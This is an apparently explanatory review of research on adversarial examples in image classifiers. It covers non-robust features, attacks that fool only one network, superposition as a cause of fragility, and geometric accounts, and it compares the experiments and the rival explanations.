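A non-robust feature could respond to a small part of something people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose, or to an artefact of the dataset that has nothing to do with dogs. An attacker could flip either kind of feature, and both kinds could help classify test images from the same source. Springer and colleagues hypothesised that many non-robust features are of the first kind. They call such features entangled with robust ones, because the nose is also part of the larger pattern that people see.

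One experiment tested whether the non-robust features are separate artefacts. It used networks trained on the random-target and fixed-target datasets. These networks should rely on non-robust features. The test images were then rebuilt using adversarially trained networks, so that only robust features should predict the label. If the non-robust features were separate artefacts, the random-target network should do no better than guessing on these images, and the fixed-target network should do worse, because it learned to link robust features to the wrong classes.

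The table gives the accuracy of both networks. The columns for rebuilt images show the ℓ2 budget of the adversarially trained network that guided the rebuilding. ImageNet-9 is a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, at 64 by 64 pixels:

| Network and dataset | Ordinary test images | Rebuilt, 1/16 | Rebuilt, 1/4 | Rebuilt, 1/2 | Rebuilt, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-target, CIFAR-10 | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
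| Fixed-target, CIFAR-10 | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| Random-target, ImageNet-9 | 49.2% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| Fixed-target, ImageNet-9 | 38.3% | 23.2% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

Leakage could explain the random-target results, so the fixed-target results are better evidence. In the fixed-target experiments, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only one to four points above the 10% expected from guessing, but accuracy on ImageNet-9 is about twice the roughly 11% expected from guessing.

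The experiment can't fully distinguish entanglement from a flaw in the rebuilding, because both would raise accuracy. If features are entangled, drawing a dog's head will also draw the texture of its nose, which the fixed-target network can use. But the rebuilding may also leave useful non-robust patterns that are unrelated to anything visible.

If Springer and colleagues are right, adversarial perturbations make non-robust features look stranger than they are. A perturbation looks like noise because the attacker changes only the small, fragile parts of a pattern.

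They also found that networks share robust features more widely than non-robust ones. A standard network recognised 79.9% of CIFAR-10 test images rebuilt with a slightly robust network (a budget of 1/16), but only 58.3% of those rebuilt with another standard network. Attacks made on slightly robust networks also transferred better, especially when aimed at a particular wrong class. So even two standard networks trained on the same photographs probably share only some of their non-robust features.

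### Is the second network just copying the first?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels on unaltered images. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these images with their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

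He also trained a network to recognize handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy, then used it to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network, trained only on these pictures and labels, correctly classified 91.0% of real digits. Adjusting the brightness and contrast of the clothes pictures to match the digits raised this to 94.5%.

Wallace argues that these results and those of Ilyas and colleagues are both examples of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. The labels contain information about the first network, so the second can partly recover the first network's features. On this view, a network can learn from wrong labels without adversarial perturbations.

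Engstrom and colleagues reply that this supports their hypothesis. Their experiments worked across different architectures, so the second network can't have copied the first one's weights. It could only have learned the same features, and those features must be useful because they help on new images. They explain Wallace's CIFAR-10 result in the same way. A partly trained network may link green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A new network then learns the same link, which helps it recognise real frogs.

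Wallace is right that a network can learn from wrong labels without perturbations, but his labels depend on how each image looks. In the fixed-target dataset, every horse is labelled "ship", whatever is in the background. Without the perturbations, a network would learn to call horses ships, so the perturbations must supply whatever helps the network recognise ordinary horses.

A second network also needs more than labels that match the first network's outputs. The first network assigns Nakkiran's non-transferring adversarial examples to their new labels, but a second network trained on them learns almost nothing. When Crawford and colleagues repeated his experiment, accuracy on ordinary test images was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed targets. Distillation alone therefore doesn't explain why a second network learns so much more from ordinary adversarial examples, whose labels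 also match the first network's outputs.

Still, the clothes experiment makes it harder to say that a feature is simply "in" an image. A dress labelled 8 doesn't contain an 8 in any ordinary sense. It has that label because the first network responded to it as it responds to an 8. Similarly, a cat attacked towards "deer" may contain nothing of a deer except a pattern that certain networks respond to. The accuracy on ordinary photographs connects this pattern to real deer.

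### How perturbations pass on what a network has learned

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) studies this copying mathematically, for a network with one hidden layer and training inputs that are all at right angles to one another. It finds that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough information for a second network to learn from. Under mild conditions, the second network's decision boundary matches that of a network trained on the original data, except in certain regions.

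The averaging classifier from the last section gives a simple picture of this. Take 100 training inputs of length 1, all at right angles, with labels yₙ of +1 or −1. The first classifier's weights are the average of the inputs multiplied by their labels. An attack of length 0.05 in the direction of these weights contains a small amount of every training input, namely 0.005yₙxₙ for each n. The attacker adds this to an image whose new label is +1 and subtracts it from one whose new label is −1. If the new labels tₙ are random, the second classifier's weights are

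$$w'=\sum_{n=1}^{100}\left(0.01\,t_n+0.005\,y_n\right)x_n$$

For the training input xₙ, the score is 0.01tₙ + 0.005yₙ, so the second classifier outputs the random label tₙ. For a new input that is equally similar to every training input of its own class and equally dissimilar to every input of the other class, the random terms mostly cancel. Their total is typically about 0.1, while the terms with the true labels add up to 0.5, with both totals multiplied by the degree of similarity. The second classifier therefore usually gives the same answer as the first, and the random labels cause errors mainly near individual training inputs.

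This calculation works even if the original labels have no pattern. Wallace trained a network on 32 random points in a square, each with a random label, until it had learned all 32 labels. He then made adversarial examples by perturbing the points by at most 0.12 in ℓ∞ norm. A second network, trained only on these examples with their wrong labels, assigned the original labels to 23 of the 32 original points, compared with about 16 expected from guessing. There was no useful feature to find, but the perturbations still passed on some of what the first network had memorised.

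Copying therefore doesn't prove that a feature is useful, but accuracy on new images does, because memorised labels would not help there.

### A perfect classifier from data that look mislabelled

Data can also look almost completely mislabelled when the perturbations contain no useful information. In *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, Hayes (2020) studied adversarial training on two Gaussian classes, with a mean of μ in every coordinate for label +1 and −μ for label −1. When the ℓ∞ budget ε is much larger than μ, the attack can push nearly every training input to the wrong side of the boundary, but a linear classifier can still reach the best possible standard accuracy.

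With one coordinate, the classifier has a single weight θ, and any positive value gives the best accuracy. For the simplest loss and a step size η, each training step changes the weight on average by

$$\eta\left(\mu-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)\right)$$

With μ = 1, ε = 1.5 and η = 0.5, a positive weight falls by 0.25 at each step and a negative weight rises by 1.25. A weight that starts just above zero drops below zero, jumps to about 1, and then takes several steps to fall back. It is positive five-sixths of the time. In general, the share of time it is positive is about (1 + μ/ε)/2, which is always more than half. But when the budget ε is 20μ, the share is only 52.5%, so whether training produces a good classifier depends largely on when it stops.

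With 100 coordinates, Hayes reached perfect test accuracy for budgets of 1.5, 2 and 4 times μ. At ten times μ, two common losses gave test accuracy between 80% and 90%, while accuracy with a third varied between 0% and 100% during training.

The result does not carry over to photographs. When Hayes adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 127/255, its accuracy never rose above 10%. The mechanism also differs from the one in the fixed-target experiment. In the Gaussian case, the attack changes as the classifier changes, and the useful information is the original difference between the class means. In the fixed-target dataset, the attacks are finished before the second network starts training, and the visible content points to the wrong class. The Gaussian example therefore doesn't explain the fixed-target result, but it is a reason not to assume that learning from seemingly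 wrong labels always has the same cause.

### Are the features useful to other kinds of learner?

If non-robust features are a real part of photographs, we might expect them to help a network that learns without labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* tests this with three self-supervised methods, which create a training task from the images themselves:

- In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image, and different representations to other images.
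- In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches.
- In diffusion, it learns to remove added noise.

The researchers used a supervised network, trained with labels, to build one training set with only robust features and another with only non-robust features. They applied supervised learning and the three self-supervised methods to each set, then fitted a linear classifier to each resulting representation. For each method, they divided the accuracy on ordinary test images by the accuracy the same method reaches when it trains on ordinary images. A feature set's score is the lowest of its four ratios.

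On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. The low ratios for non-robust features came mainly from the self-supervised methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features had a ratio of 0.645 with supervised learning, but only 0.141 with diffusion.

Making the non-robust features from self-supervised networks gave a similar pattern. Each row below is a CIFAR-10 training set built from one type of network, and the columns show the test accuracy of each method trained on it:

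| Source of the non-robust features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each set of features worked best for the method it came from, though the masked-image features helped contrastive learning almost as much. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same.

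The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular way of learning and do not capture what is really in the images. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training images so that a network links it to a label. A network can learn such a mark well even though it has nothing to do with cats or dogs.

The comparison with backdoor marks fails because non-robust features help to classify ordinary photographs, while a backdoor mark is absent from those photographs and so can't help. Non-robust features must therefore reflect some real regularity in the photographs, even if only some learners use it.

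Self-supervised learners might also ignore these features simply because the features are faint and training provides no labels that match them. In the main experiment, each non-robust image was an ordinary photograph with a change of at most 0.5 in ℓ2 length, and its label matched only the change. Training on those labels teaches a supervised network that the object visible in the photograph is irrelevant. Training without labels provides no such signal, and the object is far more prominent than the change. The change accounts for only about 0.03% of the squared pixel values in a typical CIFAR-10 image, so a network trained to reconstruct pixels would barely reduce its error by representing it.

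Non-robust features are therefore better described as specific to a task than as unreal. The experiments do weaken the broader claim that these features are in the data for any learner to find. They also limit how well the features explain why attacks transfer between networks, since shared data alone do not make two networks vulnerable to the same attacks.

Even for supervised networks, a feature that is useful on average can mislead on some photographs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to misleading non-robust features. Some such images would exist even without misleading features, because two imperfect classifiers rarely make exactly the same mistakes.

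### Why do robustified data lose their effect under larger attacks?

The robustified dataset was the other main evidence for the 2019 hypothesis. Ordinary training on it produced a partly robust network, apparently because the rebuilding had removed non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues found that this robustness disappears under larger ℓ∞ attacks:

| Training | Unmodified images | 3/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
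|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, ordinary images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| Standard, robustified images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Standard, control images | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Under attacks of size 8/255, the network trained on robustified images is no more robust than the control, whose training images came from a standard network. Adversarial training still gives 61.6% accuracy against attacks of this size, so the first network's lack of robustness can't be explained by the attacks being much larger than those in the 2019 experiment.

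*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* also reports weak robustness in networks trained on robustified images. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, supervised networks reached 12.4% accuracy, but only 4.3% without data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images). Self-supervised networks did worse, with accuracy as low as 0.2% on one robustified dataset and 1.2% on another. The researchers conclude that vulnerability comes from the model as well as the data, so robust features alone are not enough to make a network robust.

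Crawford and colleagues tested whether robustified data leave a network exposed to adversarial bugs, the quirks of a single trained model. If so, most successful attacks should fail to transfer to other copies of the network. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks failed to transfer by their measure, meaning that they changed the copies' average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between classes. Most of the attacks therefore seemed to use features that the copies shared.

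They then used the network trained on robustified images to rebuild the dataset a second time. With a robust network, the rebuilt images should look like the class in their label, but most looked like the photographs the rebuilding started from, as they do with a standard network. This suggests that non-robust features had re-emerged during training.

Entanglement explains how this can happen. In the two-coordinate data from earlier, x₁ is robust and x₂ is fragile, but both always match the label. Suppose x₁ is the shape of a dog's head and x₂ is the texture of its nose. If rebuilding the head also rebuilds the nose, the robustified data still contain both coordinates. Standard training can then use x₂, as it did on the original data. Adversarial training avoids this because it penalises the network for using x₂.

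The two papers agree that a dataset alone can't make a network use robust features, but they explain the failure differently. If robustified data left only model-specific bugs, we could keep the data and add a defence against those bugs, but if non-robust features come back, the training method has to discourage them directly. Crawford and colleagues have the more specific evidence because they examined the attacks that succeeded.

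This evidence is still indirect because the copies all trained on the same rebuilt images. They might share a weakness caused by the rebuilding, and attacks on that weakness would transfer between them even if it didn't help classify ordinary photographs. A better test would be to make a fixed-target dataset by attacking the network trained on robustified images. If a new network learned to classify ordinary photographs from this dataset, the features that returned would be useful.

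## Do all adversarial examples come from non-robust features?

Not all adversarial examples come from non-robust features. In 2019, Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool one trained network but almost never fool another of the same design. A new network trained on them learns nothing that helps it classify ordinary photographs. He calls such examples bugs. Standard projected gradient descent (PGD) mostly finds examples that do use non-robust features, so the kind of example researchers find depends on the search method they use.

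### Attacks that fool only one network

An attack that turns a dog into an airplane may make the picture slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. Blue is a real clue to the airplane class, so the attack has added a useful feature. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points, and changed the image to lower the sum of two losses:

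$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the wrong class t. The second keeps the ten other networks on the true class y. Making the dog bluer would raise the second term, so the attack has to find changes that only f responds to.

Nakkiran then tried the results on a newly trained network that had played no part in the attack:

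| Attack | Reaches the target class on the attacked network | Reaches it on a new network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% |

He also built fixed-target datasets from these images, labelling each one with the class after its true one. A network trained on his ℓ∞ examples learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels, so it gave the next class for 75.9% of ordinary test images and the true class for 2.5%.

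The results for standard PGD support the 2019 hypothesis less strongly than the original experiment did. Engstrom and colleagues argued that if PGD added only weak traces of useful patterns, a new network would still rely mainly on the visible content and predict the next class more often than the true one. Their network predicted the true class far more often. But in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ version, the network trained on PGD examples predicted the true class for 23.7% of test images and the next class for 40.4%. With the ℓ2 attack, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. PGD examples clearly contain useful patterns, but whether those patterns outweigh the visible content depends on the attack.

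### A fragile network on data without fragile features

Nakkiran argues that the task in his other example has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition (he considers the 2019 definition vacuous). Each image is either all white, with pixel values near 1, or all black, with values near −1. Every value includes random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the images have the wrong label.

A robust rule is easy to find. The sign of the sum of the pixels gives the colour of every image, and an attacker who can change each value by less than 0.9 can't change that sign. Nakkiran trained an 18-layer network on 10,000 such images. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but by the time it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its output on almost every test image.

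The wrong labels make the network easy to fool. About 1,000 training images are mislabelled, and they differ from correctly labelled images of the same colour only in their noise. To fit them, the network's output has to change steeply over short distances. But a typical test image differs from the nearest mislabelled image by about 0.19 in at least one pixel. If the network were wrong only at the mislabelled images, it would withstand changes almost 20 times as large as the ones that fool it. Its mistakes must therefore extend well beyond those images.

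*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) proved that fitting wrong labels creates adversarial risk for any data distribution. It also showed that a learning algorithm's preference for certain functions can amplify the effect, as the squares suggest. But it found that uniformly random wrong labels do more harm than the labelling mistakes typical of real datasets, so fitting wrong labels probably matters less for photographs than the squares suggest.

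Engstrom and colleagues accepted both of Nakkiran's demonstrations. They replied that they had never claimed that features were the only cause.

### How common is each kind?

Crawford and colleagues use the test described earlier to score how far each attack moves the average output of four more copies of the network, measured by the Jensen–Shannon distance between class probabilities. A score near 0 indicates a bug, and a score near 1 indicates a change to a feature the copies share.

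The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for targeted PGD with 100 steps. "Bugs" is the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.1. SAM is sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method explained below.

| Budget | Standard: accuracy | Standard: bugs | SAM: accuracy | SAM: bugs | Adversarial: accuracy | Adversarial: bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% | – | – |
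| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Weak attacks on the standard network mostly exploit bugs, while strong ones almost always use shared features. The adversarially trained network shows the same shift, but at much larger attack budgets. Crawford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes features more robust and also protects against bugs.

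The evidence that adversarial training protects against bugs is mixed. At a perturbation size of 5/255, bugs account for errors on about 14% of all test images for the standard network and 9% for the adversarially trained one. At 8/255, they account for errors on about 0.2% for the standard network and 14% for the adversarially trained one. The protection looks stronger on house numbers (SVHN), where bugs made up 9.4% of successful attacks on the adversarially trained network at 8/255.

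Bugs can also be common even when PGD finds few of them. At 8/255, PGD finds almost none on the standard CIFAR-10 network, but Nakkiran's attack succeeded on 98.6% of images at that budget. PGD follows the steepest increase in the attacker's objective, and with enough budget this leads it to change features. The table therefore describes only what PGD finds, and a different attack would give a different mix.

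### Fewer bugs, but no more robust features

Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around individual adversarial examples. A bug lies in a narrow dip in the loss, so a small random change to the image makes the attack fail. Around an example that uses shared features, the loss is about as flat as it is around an ordinary photograph.

This suggested testing sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, which favours parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly:

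$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|v\|\le\rho} L(\theta+v, x, y)\right]$$

The formula resembles the one for adversarial training, except that the worst-case change v applies to the parameters instead of the image. Researchers had already found that SAM makes networks slightly more robust without lowering standard accuracy, and suggested that it encourages them to learn robust features.

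Crawford and colleagues found a different explanation. SAM cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but left the features as fragile as before. They measured fragility by searching for the smallest change that both alters the shared features and fools the attacked network. This change averaged 0.013 in the ℓ∞ norm (about 3 levels out of 255) for both the standard and SAM networks, and 0.051 (about 13 levels) for the adversarially trained network.

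SAM therefore helps only while the attacker's budget is too small to change the features. At a budget of 1/255, its accuracy was 12.6 points higher than with standard training, but at 8/255 it was almost zero. This result comes close to directly testing Engstrom and colleagues' claim that a network with fewer bugs remains vulnerable.

### Does transfer show that an attack uses a feature?

These results depend on the assumption that an attack which also affects the copies must have changed a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues give two reasons for this assumption. First, Nakkiran found that a new network learns almost nothing from training on non-transferring examples. Second, such examples are unstable. When the researchers flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured images as they had during training, 95.1% of PGD examples kept their target label, but only 3.9% of the non-transferring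 examples did. The network returned to the original label for 85.7% of the non-transferring examples.

Other studies show that transfer depends heavily on which networks are compared. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), transfer was strongly associated with shared pretraining, where both detectors started from the same previously trained network. Transfer of one type of attack depended more on a shared design, while transfer of another depended more on shared pretraining and training data. A failed transfer may therefore only mean that the two networks differ too much in design or training.

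*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that plain PGD examples transfer weakly between standard networks of different designs, but more strongly between robust (adversarially trained) ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks made on robust networks also transfer better to other targets. Its explanation is that robust networks respond to the visible parts of objects, so attacks made on these networks disturb features that most networks use. If that's right, some of the attacks that transfer best rely least on the invisible patterns described by the 2019 hypothesis.

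Transfer shows that networks share a weakness, but that weakness may or may not be a useful feature. Crawford and colleagues' copies have the same design, training data and training method, so their measure may count a shared quirk as a feature. It may also count a useful feature as a bug if only the attacked network learned it. A more direct test would sort PGD examples into groups by score, train a network of a different design on each group with the attack's labels, and test it on ordinary photographs. If the score identifies useful features, networks trained on high-scoring groups should be much more accurate than those trained on low-scoring ones.

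### How stored features interfere

Some researchers look for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores features. A network can represent each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. If the layer has 20 entries, at most 20 directions can be at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from any given input, the network can store many more than 20 by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small models in 2022 and suggested that it might cause adversarial examples.

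Let feature i have direction vᵢ, of length 1, and strength aᵢ. The layer's output h is the sum of the directions multiplied by their strengths. To read feature j, the network takes the inner product of h with vⱼ:

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. Suppose the layer stores 100 features in its 20 dimensions, and feature j has an inner product of 0.2 or −0.2 with each of the other 99. This is about the typical overlap when 100 directions are spread evenly over 20 dimensions. If four other features are present at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel and typically amount to about 0.4, which is small enough that the network can learn to ignore it.

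An attacker can do much more by changing all 99 features at once. Each changes by only 0.05, up or down according to the sign of its overlap, and the reading of feature j rises by

$$99 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.99$$

The network now computes a value for feature j that is close to full strength, although the feature's true strength is still zero. If the directions had been at right angles, changing the other features would not have affected this value. Small changes with the right signs add up in the same way across the many weak coordinates in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. But those coordinates all carried information about the label, while features with overlapping directions may be unrelated to each other.

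### Attacks that follow the interference

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an artificial task. Each input contains separate pieces of evidence for each of k classes, and the label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network has to compress the input into m dimensions before classifying it. The researchers can recompute the true label after any change to the input, so they count an attack only if it changes the network's output without changing the true label.

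For this network, the best ℓ2 attack has a simple formula. To move an input from class j to class k, the attacker should change each piece of evidence in proportion to

$$v_i^\top\left(w_k-w_j\right)$$

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that piece, and w_k and w_j are the directions it uses to read the two classes. The attacker changes even evidence for unrelated classes if its direction overlaps with the difference. PGD doesn't use this formula, but it found nearly the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction.

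Fitting more classes into the same number of dimensions made the network more fragile. With two dimensions and an attack budget of 0.2, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network stored the classes at right angles to each other, and the researchers found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts.

The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the pieces of evidence occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When evidence for certain pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33% transferred. A stronger pattern of correlations across all the classes made the networks arrange their directions in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

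This is another reason to doubt that transfer measures feature use. Nearly every attack transferred, even though a wider network on the same task would not have had this weakness. However, the correlations that determined the arrangement also made evidence for one class some evidence for its neighbours, so a defender of the 2019 hypothesis could argue that the attacks used weakly useful features.

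Stevinson and colleagues then trained CIFAR-10 image classifiers that had a narrow layer before the output. An attack that made a classifier label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", much as the overlaps between class directions predicted. Across attacks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

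However, widening the layer barely improved robustness. Under attack at 2/255, accuracy was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, even though accuracy on unmodified images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability isn't just a symptom of low capacity. Ten classes fit into ten dimensions without overlapping, so the result also suggests that crowding in the last layer isn't the main reason these classifiers are fragile. Features may still interfere in earlier layers. The researchers claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, and they say other causes exist.

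### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If interference makes networks fragile, adversarial training might reduce that interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this link in both directions in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their small models compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and try to reconstruct them, so an attack succeeds by making the reconstruction worse. To control superposition, they varied how often each feature is present. Models that stored more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped when they stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

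Gorton and Lewis then trained new models on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. These robust models stored fewer features per dimension and had about half the average interference of standard models. But they withstood attacks even better than expected from their lower superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that robustness depends on the arrangement of the features as well as their number.

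Nobody can count the features in a real image network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study an 18-layer ImageNet classifier. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's output from a few active entries in a long list of candidate features. The autoencoders rebuilt the layers of adversarially trained classifiers more accurately than those of standard classifiers, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They also found that PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by switching on many features at once.

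This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the small models, because Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in the ImageNet classifier and see whether robustness changed too. Adversarial training may also make a layer easier to rebuild by simplifying its contents, regardless of how much its features overlap.

In August 2026, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* proposed that adversarially trained models have less superposition because they discard non-robust features and so have fewer features to store. It used the same kind of small model, but with 30 strong features, scaled up by a factor of 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled down to 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The standard model kept all 100 features at two of these levels.

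The match is less surprising given how large the attack is compared with the features. The attacker's ℓ2 budget is a tenth of the average input length, which is about 0.9 or more here, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker can therefore overwrite a weak feature completely, so the model gains almost nothing by storing it. The study shows that adversarial training discards features that an attacker can overwrite, but it can't show that real classifiers discard the fragile patterns that predict a class, because its data have no class labels.

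Adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated how many neurons a layer would need to carry its features without interference. If feature i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activity, this number is

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Ten equally active features give F = 10, and rarely active features add little. Dividing F by the actual number of neurons gives the degree of superposition.

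With two classes, adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it lowered F by up to 60%. Narrow networks lost features, while wide ones gained them. In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, F fell in the early layers but rose sharply in the later ones. A network can therefore become more robust while its superposition increases, which contradicts the simple claim that more superposition means more vulnerability.

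The two sets of results may be compatible. Bereska and colleagues find that adversarial training removes features when the task is hard for the network's size, and ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, is hard for an 18-layer network. But if this explains the results, superposition is a poor general measure of fragility, because its relation to robustness changes with the task and the network.

### Do fragile networks accept too many images?

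In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. Real cat photographs vary in relatively few ways. If the images that a network confidently labels "cat" vary in thousands of ways, they fill so much of pixel space that any picture of a dog will be close to one of them.

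To sample the set, the researchers start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network is confident. They then measure the variance λⱼ of the samples in each direction and calculate the participation ratio:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The participation ratio, d, is 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in a class. Another method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, d was more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for a standard network and about 20 for photographs.

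The pattern also held for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions rather than to predict fixed labels. CLIP gave more than 135,000 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of random letters.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower dimensions. The most robust network still had a participation ratio of about 250. Samples from nearly all the networks looked like noise, but a few from the most robust ones were recognisable. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the horse, dog and deer samples looked like those animals, and the participation ratios for those classes were between 80 and 140.

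A calculation with idealised shapes shows why dimension could matter. If the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a 3,072-dimensional space, the average squared distance to it from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as d rises. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but changing every colour value by 8/255 moves an image a distance of only 1.74. The idealised sets are therefore still too far away to explain adversarial examples, although the distances measured for real networks do fall close to zero as the dimension rises.

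The high figures for standard networks may mostly reflect the noise that the sampling started from. By the same formula, a million images of pure random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size, close to the measured values. A tiny change is enough to make a fragile network confident, so its samples remain almost pure noise, while the large change required for a robust network leaves a visible pattern. If so, the high dimension results from the fragility and doesn't explain it.

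The 90% confidence threshold is also a problem because it is much stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60–70% confident even on test images they classify correctly. Scaling down a network's confidence would shrink the set of inputs that pass the threshold without changing the network's predicted labels or robust accuracy.

Assigning a high-dimensional set of images to each class doesn't always make a classifier fragile, either. In Nakkiran's black-and-white task, the robust rule assigns about half of all possible images to each colour. Both sets have as many dimensions as the image space, yet the rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 to the images that occur in the task. Salvatore and colleagues may still be right that robust recognition of photographs requires low-dimensional sets, but this doesn't follow from geometry alone.

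### Where the accounts conflict and how to test them

Superposition and non-robust features can describe the same attack. Suppose a network stores a faint texture in a direction that overlaps with its direction for "deer", so adding the texture to a cat photograph raises the deer score. If the texture is more common in deer photographs than in others, the attack uses a non-robust feature of the data. If it isn't, the overlap is an accident of how the network stores features, and the adversarial example is a bug. In both cases, superposition explains how the texture raises the deer score.

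Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition also explains why networks can learn from adversarial examples with wrong labels, because the attacks contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. But learning these combinations can improve accuracy on ordinary photographs only if those photographs contain them too. In that case, the combinations are themselves useful features, as the 2019 paper defines them.

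The accounts do disagree about where fragility comes from. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what its direction overlaps with. Ilyas and colleagues argue that photographs contain predictive patterns that are easy to flip, so training only for accuracy encourages a network to use them, however many dimensions it has. Giving every layer more dimensions, with the same data and standard training, should therefore reduce fragility much more if interference from overlapping features is the main cause than if these patterns are. Stevinson and colleagues' experiment with the last layer favours Ilyas and colleagues' account, but nobody has done the equivalent for features in the earlier layers of a real network.

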